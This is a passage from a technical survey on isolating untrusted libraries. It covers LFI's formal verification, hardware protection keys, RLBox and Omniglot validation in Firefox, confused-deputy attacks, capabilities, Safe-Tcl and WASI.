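Sotoudeh and Yedidia first wrote down an invariant, *I*, a condition that the registers must satisfy before every instruction. In the simpler of LFI's two memory layouts, *I* requires that:

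- `x21` holds the start of the region
- `x18` and the stack pointer are inside the region or within 128 MiB of it
- the next instruction to run is inside the region
- `x30`, which holds the return address, points into the region or to one of three entry points of the runtime

They then proved that whenever *I* holds before a permitted instruction runs, no access outside the region succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or *I* holds again. By induction, a program that starts with *I* true can run any number of permitted instructions without escaping the region.

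The 128 MiB margin exists because some instructions move the stack pointer slightly past the edge of the region. The runtime leaves 4 GiB of unused addresses on both sides, so an access there stops the program. Arm does not always specify whether a processor writes data before or after it detects such a fault. The researchers therefore proved the stronger claim that no harmful access occurs even if the fault always comes last.

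ARM64 instructions are 32 bits long, so there are 2³² possible ones. The researchers ran the verifier on all of them to find those it accepts. For each accepted instruction, they converted Arm's formal description of its effects to logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can all be true together, then looked for a starting state that satisfies *I* but leads to a violation. If there is no such state, the instruction is safe. This took about 20 hours for each of the two layouts on a machine with 160 cores. The invariant is about 20 lines long.

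The process found no bugs in the verifier, but it did find errors and omissions in LFI's written specification, for example about the memory around the first and last sandboxes. The result depends on Arm's description being accurate, and the researchers had to disable some of the description's code for atomic instructions, which coordinate threads, because their tools could not handle it. They did not verify the runtime. The proof also does not cover Intel and AMD processors, where LFI has to recognise whole sequences of instructions, and there are too many sequences to check one by one.

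### Protection by the processor

Some processors can divide memory within a single process. With Intel's memory protection keys (MPK), the kernel assigns one of 16 keys to each page, a fixed-size block of memory. A register in each processor core determines which keys are usable. Before a call, the binding sets this register so that only the library's pages are accessible, and it restores the old setting afterwards. Neither step involves the kernel, and the library runs at full speed because its memory accesses need no extra instructions. *NanoZone* (2025) cites an overhead of less than 2% for protecting a web server's encryption keys this way.

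The processor checks every access against the register, but any code in the process can change the register. This makes switching fast but also means that the keys alone cannot confine hostile code. Sartakov (2026) says in *Complets* that this is why engineers have mostly treated MPK and Arm's equivalent as protection against faults.

Arm has announced a successor in which tables managed by the operating system control what each component may access and how it may switch to another. Sartakov's prototype, tested on Arm's software model of the processor, needs about 75 instructions to switch in one direction and still depends on a small piece of trusted code at each crossing. Protection keys can also work with SFI. LLVM's documentation describes a mode in which LFI restricts only jumps and system calls and leaves memory accesses to a mechanism such as MPK.

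Many microcontrollers, the small processors in embedded devices, have no separate address spaces. RISC-V's physical memory protection (PMP) instead lets privileged code set the address ranges that less privileged code may use, and the less privileged code cannot change them. Schuermann, Thomas and Levy explain how a host can call a library across such a boundary. The host places the arguments in registers and on a separate stack, lowers the privilege level and jumps to the function. It sets the return address to an instruction the library may not run, so when the function finishes, the processor raises a fault and returns control to the host.

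The hardware supports only a few memory ranges, so the host gives the library large blocks and cannot set permissions for each object. PMP also does not ensure that the function returns, but the host can set a timer to interrupt it.

The table compares how long it takes to call a function that returns immediately. For LFI, it gives the time to switch from one sandbox to another and start running code there. LFI's time is from Yedidia, and the others are from Schuermann and colleagues. Multiplying each time by the processor's clock speed gives the approximate number of cycles, which is a fairer comparison between such different machines.

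| Mechanism | Processor | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intel, 2.2 GHz | 13.7 ns | 30 |
| Protection keys | Intel, 2.2 GHz | 98.9 ns | 220 |
| Separate process | Intel, 2.2 GHz | 10,870 ns | 24,000 |
| None | RISC-V, 24 MHz | 170 ns | 4 |
| Physical memory protection | RISC-V, 24 MHz | 6,570 ns | 160 |
| LFI | Apple M1, 3.2 GHz | 17 ns | 50 |

PMP takes about as many cycles as protection keys, although it also changes the privilege level. It looks slow in nanoseconds only because the test processor was slow. Switching to a different library adds 3.9 microseconds, because the host has to set up the ranges again.

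### Strong and weak runtimes

Omniglot can use various isolation mechanisms, each through its own runtime. Schuermann and colleagues call a runtime strong if it protects the host even from a hostile library. Such a runtime must confine the library to memory that the host has explicitly made available. It must also control when the library's code runs, because Omniglot checks values in the library's memory and then reads them in place, without copying them. A library that kept running in the background could change a value after the check.

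The runtime for Tock, an operating system for embedded devices with a kernel written in Rust, isolates native code strongly. It uses physical memory protection (PMP) and runs the library at a lower privilege level. The library cannot make standard system calls or start threads.

The Linux runtime, which uses protection keys, is weak because a library can call the kernel directly, and some kernel services can change memory protection or run code in the background. The runtime doesn't block these services, so developers have to trust the library not to use them, inspect its code, or add a filter that restricts its system calls. The runtime is still useful for a library that is merely buggy. If the library writes outside its memory by mistake, the processor raises a fault and the host receives an error value instead of corrupted data.

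The same binding works with both runtimes, so a developer cannot tell which guarantee applies from the Rust code that calls the library. If an attacker can take over an image decoder with a malformed file, the host needs a strong runtime to contain it, even if the decoder's developers are honest. The same holds for any component that might adapt to its boundary.

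## Checking what a sandboxed library returns and when it calls back

Isolation keeps a library out of the host's memory, but the host still reads the library's results and acts on them. Suppose a sandboxed image decoder returns a row number, and the host uses it to calculate where to write the next row of pixels. If the number is far too large, the host overwrites its own data. The isolation mechanism does not block this write, because the host's own code performs it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker who lacks a permission tricks a program that has the permission into misusing it.

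### Attacks through return values alone

*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed how much damage return values alone can do to a trusted program running on an untrusted operating system. Overshadow, a system for running such programs, encrypts the program's memory whenever the kernel is running and detects any changes to it. But the program still has to make system calls, and the kernel chooses what they return.

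Checkoway and Shacham's simplest target is a program that only allocates 100 bytes with `malloc`. `malloc` gets its memory from the kernel through system calls that return an address. A malicious kernel can return an address that the program already uses, so that the program overwrites its own data. With a carefully chosen series of return values, they could make any program that uses `malloc` run arbitrary code. The attack took 111 lines of code, on top of about 500 lines of reusable changes to Linux. They tested it on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel and did not claim to have broken Overshadow, which may handle some of these calls specially.

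Another attack uses `getpid`, a system call that returns the current process's ID. The Apache web server starts several child processes, which all inherit the same pool of random data. Each child mixes in its process ID and the time so that they don't generate the same random values for their encrypted connections. A malicious kernel can return the same ID and time to two children, record a connection to the first, and replay it to the second. Unless the application has its own replay protection, a customer's payment could go through twice.

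Checking the process number would not reveal this attack, because an operating system may reuse the number of a process that has ended. Apache relies on the number being different each time, which `getpid` does not guarantee. Checkoway and Shacham concluded that this kind of protection is better suited to specialised programs whose developers have examined every exchange with the operating system than to unmodified general-purpose programs.

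### What went wrong in Firefox

Web browsers use dozens of third-party libraries to decode images, audio, fonts and other content. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe how they sandboxed several of these libraries inside the renderer, the process that handles a web page's content. The renderer's developers had written it assuming that the libraries were trustworthy.

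The team first tried to add the missing checks by hand. *The Road to Less Trusted Code* (Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the team had expected isolation to be the hard part, but it was easy and the checks were much harder. The team kept finding cases it had missed, and the patches became so unwieldy that it abandoned them and started again.

Most of the team's examples come from libjpeg, a library that decodes JPEG images. Firefox uses it to decode an image row by row while the data is still arriving. In these examples, libjpeg cannot access Firefox's memory, but an attacker has taken control of the library, for instance with a malicious image.

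The most basic mistake was using a value from the library without checking it. For example, libjpeg can use a callback to make Firefox skip some of the input, and Firefox then moves a pointer forward by the number of bytes libjpeg passed. A huge or negative number moves the pointer out of the buffer. Following a pointer that the library supplies is even more dangerous, because Firefox may then read or write at any address the attacker picks. Such pointers can be several levels deep in a data structure, where programmers easily overlook them.

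Firefox also leaked the address of its own decoder object by storing it in a structure that libjpeg could read. Operating systems place code and data at random addresses to make attacks harder, and a leaked address can undo this protection. Firefox read the address back from the structure during callbacks, so an attacker could replace it with the address of a fake object and control what Firefox ran next.

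Some values could change between the check and the use. To save time, Firefox and libjpeg shared the structure that contained the current row number. Firefox compared this number with the height of the image, then read it a second time to calculate where to write the row. A thread running inside the sandbox could change the number between the two reads. This bug is called a double fetch, and it is hard to spot when the two reads are in different functions.

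Callbacks remained a risk even when the library could call only functions on an approved list. After a decoding error, libjpeg calls a function that makes Firefox jump back to a previously saved point. If libjpeg calls it before Firefox has saved a point, the jump depends on uninitialised data, and an attacker may be able to choose where it goes. When Firefox decoded two images on two threads, libjpeg could also supply the same decoder object to both, so one thread could replace a buffer while the other was still reading from it.

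Garfinkel and colleagues point out that operating system kernels and enclaves share this problem with browsers. Kernels receive untrusted data from ordinary programs, and an earlier study found similar bugs in most of the enclave support software it examined.

### How RLBox tracks untrusted values

The team then wrote RLBox, a C++ library that turns many of these mistakes into compile-time errors. Everything that comes out of the sandbox starts as a tainted value, meaning that the type system keeps the host from using it until the host has checked it. For example, Firefox originally read the header of a JPEG image like this:

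```
jpeg_decompress_struct mInfo;
int status = jpeg_read_header(&mInfo, TRUE);
```

In slightly simplified form, the RLBox version is:

```
tainted<jpeg_decompress_struct*> mInfo =
    sandbox_malloc<jpeg_decompress_struct>(sandbox);
tainted<int> status =
    sandbox_invoke(sandbox, jpeg_read_header, mInfo, TRUE);
```

The structure `mInfo` is now in the sandbox's memory, where libjpeg can reach it. Code that passed the address of a structure in Firefox's memory would not compile, because only plain numbers and tainted values may enter the sandbox. This rule also prevents accidental pointer leaks. `TRUE` is a plain number, so it can stay as it was.

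A `tainted<int>` is stored in memory exactly like an `int`. The two differ only in type, so the compiler enforces most of the restrictions without slowing the running program.

Taint spreads to anything the program computes from a tainted value. The sum of a tainted and an ordinary integer is tainted, and so is anything the program reads through a tainted pointer. The program may copy tainted values, do arithmetic with them and write to the sandbox's memory through tainted pointers, but it may not use a tainted value as an `if` condition or as an index into its own arrays.

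RLBox automatically converts pointers as WebAssembly requires and checks that every tainted pointer leads into the sandbox's memory. A malicious pointer can therefore make Firefox read or overwrite the wrong part of the sandbox, but not Firefox's own data. In the six libraries the team sandboxed for its experiments, RLBox converted pointers at 297 places and added 138 of these checks. It also found 100 places where a programmer had to decide which values were acceptable.

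These rules guard against accidents, but a determined programmer can bypass them. C++ lets anyone reinterpret a tainted value as an ordinary one, and RLBox cannot prevent that.

### Copying and freezing

To turn a tainted value into an ordinary one, the programmer writes a validator, a short function that tests the value and returns a safe result. For a value already in the host's memory, such as a returned number, the programmer passes the validator to RLBox's `verify` method.

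A thread in the sandbox could change a value in the sandbox's memory after the validator checks it, so the `copyAndVerify` method first copies the value into the host's memory and then runs the validator on the copy. If a programmer uses `verify` on shared memory instead, the code does not compile.

Copying a value once is not always practical. While converting Firefox, the team found many values that several functions read and changed in turn, and local copies of them all became unmanageable. RLBox therefore provides a `freeze` method that stores a copy in the host's memory and checks on each later use that the original still matches. The host can still write to a frozen value, which updates both versions, and `unfreeze` lets the library change it again. If a programmer declares a value freezable, the compiler rejects any code that reads it before freezing it. The checks take some time,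 so programmers freeze only the values that need it. RLBox does not ensure that they find every such value, and Narayan and colleagues accept that some double fetches may remain.

Another method, `unsafeUnverified`, removes the taint without any test, which is sometimes reasonable. For example, any byte is a valid colour value, so unchecked pixel data can at worst produce a wrong picture. Firefox can therefore display decoded pixels directly from the sandbox's memory and avoid a slow copy.

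The same method lets programmers convert an application gradually. They begin with a "noop" sandbox, which enforces RLBox's types but runs the library as ordinary native code. They route library calls through this sandbox and use `unsafeUnverified` wherever the compiler complains, so the application keeps working. Then they replace each `unsafeUnverified` with a validator, testing as they go, and finally switch on real isolation.

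### What a validator should test

RLBox can show a programmer where to put a validator, but not what it should test. Narayan and colleagues distinguish two approaches and illustrate both with the row number from the JPEG decoder.

Firefox writes each decoded row to a buffer. It finds the row's position by multiplying the row number by the width of the image. For a greyscale image 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high, with one byte per pixel, the buffer has 5,000 bytes and each row fills 100 of them.

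One approach is to protect an invariant of the application, in this case that Firefox writes only inside its buffer. The validator tests whether the position is between 0 and 5,000 − 100 = 4,900. If libjpeg returns row 60, the validator rejects it because the position is 6,000. The validator accepts row 12 even when libjpeg should have returned row 7, which scrambles the image but leaves Firefox's other data safe.

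The other approach is to test whether the library follows its specification. According to libjpeg's specification, the row number never exceeds the height of the image. The validator therefore freezes the number and checks that it is at most 50. This is enough only if Firefox behaves correctly whenever libjpeg follows its specification.

That assumption matters even in this small example. Firefox counts rows from zero, so row 50 would start at position 5,000, just past the end of the buffer. The specification allows row 50, and only Firefox's loop condition excludes it. The height and width also come from the structure that libjpeg can change, so comparing the row number with the height is useful only if Firefox has made sure that both dimensions match the buffer it allocated.

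The `getpid` attack on Apache shows the same weakness more clearly, because a validator based on the specification of `getpid` would accept the repeated number. A validator based on the application's needs avoids this problem, but its author must understand what the application will do with the value.

The six libraries needed 35 different validators, most of them for JPEG and PNG images. They averaged two to four lines each, short enough for security engineers to review closely. Narayan and colleagues nonetheless found writing them the hardest part of the conversion, because it required knowledge of each kind of data.

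### Controlling callbacks

A sandboxed library can call a host function only if the host has registered it with RLBox. All of a registered function's parameters must be tainted, or the code does not compile. The library gets the address of a trampoline, a small piece of connecting code that calls the host function for it, and never receives the function's real address.

The host can also unregister a callback, which shortens the time in which an attacker can use it. RLBox can do this automatically, for example when the library function that needed the callback returns. While a callback is registered, however, the library can call it repeatedly or at a bad time, so the host function must still handle calls in an unexpected order.

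The team stopped giving libjpeg the address of the decoder object. Firefox instead keeps the address in thread-local storage, which is memory that belongs to one thread, and the callback looks it up there. The library therefore cannot alter the address or pass one thread's object to another. Firefox keeps the saved point for error handling in the same kind of storage because the team found no portable way to validate it.

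RLBox's types do not catch every mistake with callbacks. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, a guide in Firefox's source code, warns about libraries that store a callback's address in a global variable. Storing it there works in WebAssembly because each sandbox has its own copy of the variable. But with the noop sandbox, all instances share one variable, so each new instance overwrites the address that the others use.

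So far this has done no harm in Firefox. Every instance registers the same callbacks in the same order, so each registration overwrites the address with an identical one, and the trampoline finds the right instance through thread-local storage. The guide notes that programmers get no warning of this when they register a callback. If someone added data specific to one instance, callbacks could reach the wrong instance. Mozilla's automated tests would miss the error because they do not cover builds that use the noop sandbox.

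### Omniglot's expiring validations

RLBox copies shared values because the library may be running on another thread. Omniglot, the Rust framework by Schuermann and colleagues, doesn't need to copy them because it forbids the library from running in the background. But a check's result is valid only until something changes the library's memory, so Omniglot also has to track how long each result stays valid.

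An address from the library starts as a raw pointer, which safe Rust code cannot follow. The host first calls `upgrade`, which checks that the address is correctly aligned and that a value of the intended type would fit within the library's memory. If both checks pass, the host gets an `OGMutRef`, a reference it can write to. Writing is safe because it can only change the library's memory, but the host can't safely read the value yet because the bytes there may not be valid for that type.

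The host then calls `validate`. For a Boolean, `validate` checks that the byte is 0 or 1. For a string, it checks that the bytes are valid UTF-8, the text encoding Rust requires. If the check succeeds, the host gets an `OGVal`, which it can read like any other Rust value.

Some types have no such test. A Rust reference comes with guarantees about lifetime and exclusive access, and the host cannot tell from the reference's bytes whether they hold. Omniglot therefore never accepts a Rust reference from the library's memory. Instead, the host can keep the object in its own memory and give the library a symbol for it, such as a number, to pass back later.

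A checked value can become invalid even when no library code runs. Suppose the library returns two pointers to the same memory, and the host treats one as an integer and the other as a Boolean. If the host validates the Boolean and then writes 7 through the integer pointer, the byte it checked is no longer a valid Boolean.

Schuermann and colleagues use Rust's borrow checker to prevent this. A program does not compile if the host changes the library's memory or calls the library while a validated value is still in use. Locks could enforce the same rule if each validated value held a read lock and the host needed a write lock before doing either. But a program that broke the rule would then get stuck waiting for itself when it ran.

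When the host loads a library, Omniglot gives it two marker values, an access scope and an allocation scope. `validate` borrows the access scope through a shared reference, and the borrow lasts as long as the resulting `OGVal` is in use. The host needs a mutable reference to the same scope to write to the library's memory or call one of its functions. Rust does not allow shared and mutable references to one value at once, so the compiler rejects any code that uses an old `OGVal` after a write or a call. The allocation scope works the same way for `upgrade`, whose result must not outlive the memory it points to. The scopes add no work at run time.

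Schuermann and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary compression library:

1. The host allocates four bytes in the library's memory and writes the numbers 0 to 3 there.
2. It validates the four bytes and prints them.
3. It calls the library's `compress` function, which needs mutable references to both scopes, and validates the returned length.
4. If the program now tries to print the value from step 2 again, it does not compile, because `compress` may have overwritten the bytes.
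5. The host upgrades the pointer again, using the new length, and validates the compressed data before reading it.

The last step would also have prevented the problem with the snappy wrapper, which could read past the end of its buffer if the library returned too large a length. `upgrade` fails if any part of the range is outside the library's memory. If the length is wrong but the range stays inside that memory, `upgrade` succeeds, and the host may read unrelated bytes from it.

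Callbacks also expire in Omniglot, where the host sets up each one for the duration of a particular block of code. If the library jumps to any other host address, the processor raises a fault and the host receives an error.

### What the checks cost

Narayan and colleagues measured how long 11 websites took to load in a research version of Firefox with six sandboxed libraries. Software fault isolation, using Google's Native Client, raised page latency by 3% and peak memory use by 25%. Separate processes raised latency by 13% and peak memory use by 18%. Memory use rose only while content was loading.

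The figure for processes depends on careful tuning. The team reserved a processor core for the sandboxed processes and, for urgent work, let them wait in a busy loop instead of sleeping. A call then took 0.47 microseconds, compared with 7.4 microseconds with ordinary sleeping and waking and 0.22 microseconds under fault isolation. A version of Firefox that relied only on ordinary sleeping and waking loaded pages 167% more slowly.

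RLBox's run-time checks accounted for very little of the overhead. In image rendering, performance with and without them differed by less than 1%. The overhead of sandboxing was larger in programs that spend more of their time in the sandboxed library. The Apache web server handled 27% fewer requests per second when it ran a text-formatting library under RLBox.

Schuermann and colleagues measured the overhead of isolation and of the checks separately. In the table, the overhead of isolation is relative to an unprotected call, and the overhead of the checks is relative to isolation alone. The first three libraries ran in the Tock kernel with physical memory protection, and the others ran on Linux with protection keys.

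| Library | Task | Cost of isolation | Further cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLib | Compute an authentication code for 4 kB of data | 0.44% | 0% |
| LittleFS | Write a file and read it back | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| LwIP | Answer a network ping | 52.1% | 3.4% |
| Brotli | Compress and decompress 1 kB of text | 0.6% | 0% |
| libsodium | Hash 32 kB of data | 3.4% | 0% |
| libpng | Decode a small image | 12.7% | 0.8% |

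LwIP, a network library, has the highest overhead because it does little work in each call. Answering a ping took only 52 microseconds without protection, and the host had to cross the boundary for three calls and a callback. Most of the time spent on checks went to testing whether the pointer to the reply was inside the library's memory. This test takes longer when the library has more separate allocations. In Tock, it took 0.6 microseconds with one allocation and 9.4 with 64.

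Validation is fast partly because some types need little checking. Every byte is a valid 8-bit integer, so the compiler removes the check for an array of bytes. Omniglot has to examine text in full, however. In Tock, validating 8 kB of bytes took 0.23 microseconds, and validating 8 kB of text took 161.5 microseconds.

Using these systems also takes programmers' time. Sandboxing a library in Firefox took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. The time excludes the JPEG and PNG decoders, which the team converted while it was still building RLBox. For Omniglot, Schuermann and colleagues extended a standard tool to generate most of the binding, but programmers still have to rewrite existing code to use it.

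### RLBox in Firefox today

Mozilla first shipped RLBox in Firefox in 2020, on Linux and Mac, to sandbox the Graphite font library. Firefox 95 extended it to all supported platforms, according to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021). Mozilla's current guide lists six sandboxed libraries: Graphite, Ogg (a media format), Hunspell (a spelling checker), Expat (an XML parser), WOFF2 (compressed fonts) and SoundTouch (audio processing). Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C and builds it with the rest of the browser.

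None of these libraries was among the six in the latency tests, so the 3% figure does not describe today's Firefox. The JPEG decoder, for example, is not on the current list. Mozilla wrote in 2021 that some components were a poor fit because they shared too much memory with the rest of the browser or because the slowdown would be too great. Individual libraries can slow down considerably. Graphite's own code ran 85% slower in WebAssembly in 2020, although users did not notice because most of a page's loading time goes to other things.

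In 2021 Mozilla said that, "assuming we did it right", even an unknown flaw in one of the sandboxed libraries should pose no threat to Firefox. It began to pay researchers who could escape the sandbox, whether or not they had found a flaw in a library. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a search for security bugs that used Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models. One bug it lists allowed an escape from the sandbox because of a fault in the logic that verifies values as Firefox copies them.

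Narayan and colleagues stated from the start that their security claims assume every validator is correct. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that a bug in a validator is often a security bug.

### Valid values that are wrong

Omniglot relies less on validators that programmers write, because it generates its checks from Rust's types, but it also guarantees less about the values. It ensures that a Boolean from the library is either true or false, but not that the library computed it correctly. The authentication code from CryptoLib is an array of bytes, so Omniglot would accept any result of the right length, even all zeros from a faulty library.

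A wrong but valid result from an image decoder may only spoil a picture. Such a result matters more when it comes from zlib, which decompresses web pages, including their JavaScript. A compromised zlib could return a working script with an attacker's code added, and no general test of the bytes would reveal it.

The research version of Firefox limited how far such results could spread. It generally used a separate sandbox for each combination of renderer, library, website origin and type of content. An attacker who took over zlib through one site's data could then alter only content of the same type from the same site. This was practical because creating a sandbox took only one or two milliseconds, although a separate sandbox for every image would have added too much overhead.

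These checks do not help with a component whose legitimate output is already powerful enough to do harm. Narayan and colleagues considered it largely pointless to sandbox the JavaScript engine in this way. An attacker who controls the engine can run any script on the page, and so controls the web application without leaving the sandbox.

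## Deciding what untrusted code may call

A library can do harm without corrupting the host's memory or returning a bad value. If a compromised image decoder can make system calls, it can delete the user's files or send them to a stranger. The host also has to limit the component's authority, meaning what it can do outside itself. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the authority its task requires. An image decoder needs the bytes of one image and somewhere to put the pixels, but not access to the file system or the network.

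### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most operating systems give programs ambient authority. *Design principles* for Google's Fuchsia operating system describes a system as having ambient authority when a program can get access to an object just by giving its name to a service such as the kernel. On Linux or Windows, a program can normally open any file that the user who started it can open. The program supplies a path, and the kernel checks the user's permissions. The kernel does not check where the path came from or why the program is opening the file.

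Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes a permissions failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

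It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want it there. Rejecting the name BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Hardy says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file.

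Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. Some applications turned out to need more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen Boolean operators.

Hardy's preferred solution replaces file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL has no capability for it, so they cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler writes the statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the user's, so it never has to work out whose authority applies.

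Unix programs can do something similar with file descriptors, the numbers that the kernel assigns to open files. In lecture slides from UT Austin, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler, so the compiler needs no permission to open that file itself.

Hardy also reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists and performed very well. He gives no measurements, and he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based system.

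### From capability lists to objects

Dennis and Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, before Hardy's story, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, every process has a list of capabilities. Each entry identifies an object, such as a segment of memory or a directory, and specifies what the process may do with it.

Later researchers applied the idea inside programming languages. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, starts from the observation that separately written programs can interfere destructively when somebody combines them, and presents a framework that lets them cooperate with less of this risk. It builds on objects. In an object-oriented language, code that holds a reference to an object can already call the object's methods. The reference works as a capability if the language meets two conditions:

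- Code cannot forge a reference, for instance by converting a number into one.
- Code has no other way to reach the outside world, such as a global function that opens any file by name.

Code in such a language can gain authority over an existing object only if other code passes it a reference. To find out what a plugin can do, a reviewer can start with the objects the host passes to it and work out what else they let it reach.

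C fails the first condition because a C program can treat any integer as an address. To control a native library through capabilities, a host must therefore isolate the library's memory first. Most high-level languages fail the second condition because their standard libraries let any code open files.

Capabilities are easy to narrow. Suppose a host has an object for a file and wants to let a plugin read the file for a while but never write to it. In JavaScript, the host could use this function:

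```
function lend(file) {
    let target = file;
    const reader = { read: () => target.read() };
    const revoke = () => { target = null; };
    return [reader, revoke];
}
```

The host gives `reader` to the plugin and keeps `revoke`. The plugin can call `reader.read()`, which passes the request on to the file. The plugin cannot write to the file, because `reader` has no method for writing, and it cannot access the variable `target`, which is visible only inside `lend`. When the host calls `revoke()`, `target` becomes empty and every later read fails, even if the plugin has given `reader` to other code. The host also has to keep the plugin away from JavaScript's global functions, or the plugin could use them to bypass the wrapper.

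Wrappers of this kind let a capability system take back access it has granted, which some researchers had claimed to have proved impossible. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object that such proofs consider only which objects hold references to which others. The proofs leave out what the objects' code does, and in the example that code ends the plugin's access.

Capabilities do not stop a program from misusing authority it properly holds. A user could still distort Tymshare's statistics by compiling thousands of odd programs. If the compiler kept a table of its own capabilities and let users pick one by name, a user could pick the wrong one and the original problem would return. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition, for programming languages, of when a program is free of confused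 deputy attacks. It also proves that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different.

### Safe-Tcl

Safe-Tcl is an early system for confining untrusted code using Tcl, a scripting language that John Ousterhout developed at Berkeley. Nathaniel Borenstein and Marshall Rose created the first version to run scripts that arrived by email. It used two Tcl interpreters in one process, an unrestricted one for the application and a restricted one for the incoming script. At Sun Microsystems, Levy and Ousterhout generalised this design in *Safe Tcl* (1995) so that a trusted "master" interpreter could control any number of restricted ones and isolate untrusted scripts from one another.

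A restricted interpreter lacks the commands for running programs, opening files and connecting to the network, among others. The master interpreter can put back a limited version of a command as an alias. When the script calls the alias, the master runs its own procedure with the script's arguments and returns the result. Levy and Ousterhout compare this to a system call, with the master acting as the kernel. The master can change the available commands while the script is running.

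A guide from the Tcl project works through an example with Tcl's `file` command. Some of the command's operations only manipulate file names, for instance by extracting the extension, and these are harmless. Others examine or change the file system. The restricted interpreter therefore starts without `file`, and the master supplies a replacement. In slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

```
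proc checkedFile {op name} {
    if {$op in {extension dirname rootname tail}} {
        return [file $op $name]
    }
    error "file $op is not allowed here"
}
interp create -safe guest
interp alias guest file {} checkedFile
```

The last two lines create a restricted interpreter called `guest` and connect its `file` command to the procedure `checkedFile` in the master. If the script runs `file extension report.txt`, the master calls `checkedFile` with the arguments `extension` and `report.txt`. `extension` is one of the four permitted operations, so the procedure calls the real `file` command and returns `.txt`. If the script runs `file delete report.txt`, it gets an error and the file is not deleted. Because the procedure lists what it allows, it also rejects any operation that a later version of Tcl adds, until somebody adds that operation to the list.

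An alias runs with all of the master's authority, so it is a deputy like Tymshare's compiler, and a mistake in it can give that authority to the script. This one is easy to get right because the four operations only process text. Aliases that access real files need more care. Tcl's *safe*, a manual page for the current version, describes an alias for `source`, the command that loads and runs a script file. The untrusted script refers to a directory by a token, and the parent interpreter (the newer name for the master) translates the token into a real path. The script can load files only from directories listed for it, and it never sees their real paths. If a file is missing, the script gets a generic error message, and the details can go to a log it cannot read.

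An alias can also open a file or network connection and give the script the open channel, as Safari Books Online's *I/O from Safe Interpreters* explains. The channel then works much like a capability, since the script can use that file or connection without a command to open others.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Sandlock* describes this problem for AI agents, and Safe-Tcl's designers faced it too. According to its manual, an early version of Tcl 8.0 groups related permissions into named security policies and lets each script use only one during its lifetime. Otherwise a script could read local files under one policy and leak them over the network under another.

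The rule also has to cover policies that fail to load. A script could deliberately make one policy fail partway through installation, keep any commands left behind, and then request another policy. The manual therefore requires a policy to remove all traces of itself if its installation fails.

Safe-Tcl still comes with Tcl. It does not try to prevent every attack that only uses up processor time or fills the screen. Its manual describes such attacks as less serious than leaks and corruption.

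### WebAssembly's system interface

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) standardises the functions that hosts supply to WebAssembly modules for files, network connections, clocks and the like, so that the same module can run on different hosts. According to WASI's *Security*, a module starts with no access to the outside world, whatever the host process is allowed to do.

Suppose a user runs an image converter under WASI's first version, 0.1, and lets it use a directory called `photos`. Before the converter starts, the runtime opens the directory and gives the converter a handle, a small number that stands for the directory. To open `cat.jpg`, the converter passes this handle along with the file's name. It cannot open the user's tax records in another directory, because every request to open a file must start from a directory handle and the converter has none that leads there. By contrast,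 according to a copy of Wasmtime's documentation on Rust Digger, an ordinary POSIX program (one written for Unix-like systems) can request any file, and the system's security policy determines whether the request succeeds.

Guessing other numbers gives the module no new access. The runtime looks up each number in the module's own table, so a guess either matches no entry or refers to something the module already has.

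WASI 0.2 introduced components, which are modules with a typed description of what they import and export. File access, networking, clocks and random numbers are separate imports. The host can read the list of imports in the component's binary before running it, then decide which to supply and which to substitute. Under WASI's design principles, even an import that takes no handle is a capability, because the host can refuse it or replace it with its own function.

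WASI 0.3, released on June 11, 2026, made network access simpler and somewhat less explicit. In 0.2, a component had to pass a network handle to functions that open connections or look up addresses. Version 0.3 removes this handle, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole. To keep an image parser off the network while the rest of the program has access, a developer should therefore put the parser in its own component.

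According to WASI's documentation, this sandboxing is stronger than the isolation operating systems typically give processes. That is true of the default permissions, but the guarantee depends on a correct runtime. The April 2026 flaw in Wasmtime's compiler let a module bypass the runtime altogether. The functions a host adds matter just as much. If one of them runs any shell command, WASI's restrictions on file access no longer protect anything.

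### Why Java gave up its Security Manager

Java tried to achieve least privilege differently. Code could still name any file, but the standard library called the Security Manager, a part of the runtime, to check whether the operation was allowed. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) recounts the history. The first version of Java had to run applets from the web, and the Security Manager denied them access to files and network connections while trusting all local code. The library had only eight packages, so its developers could add a check before every sensitive operation. Java 1.2 extended the scheme to all code, which then needed specific permissions for specific resources.

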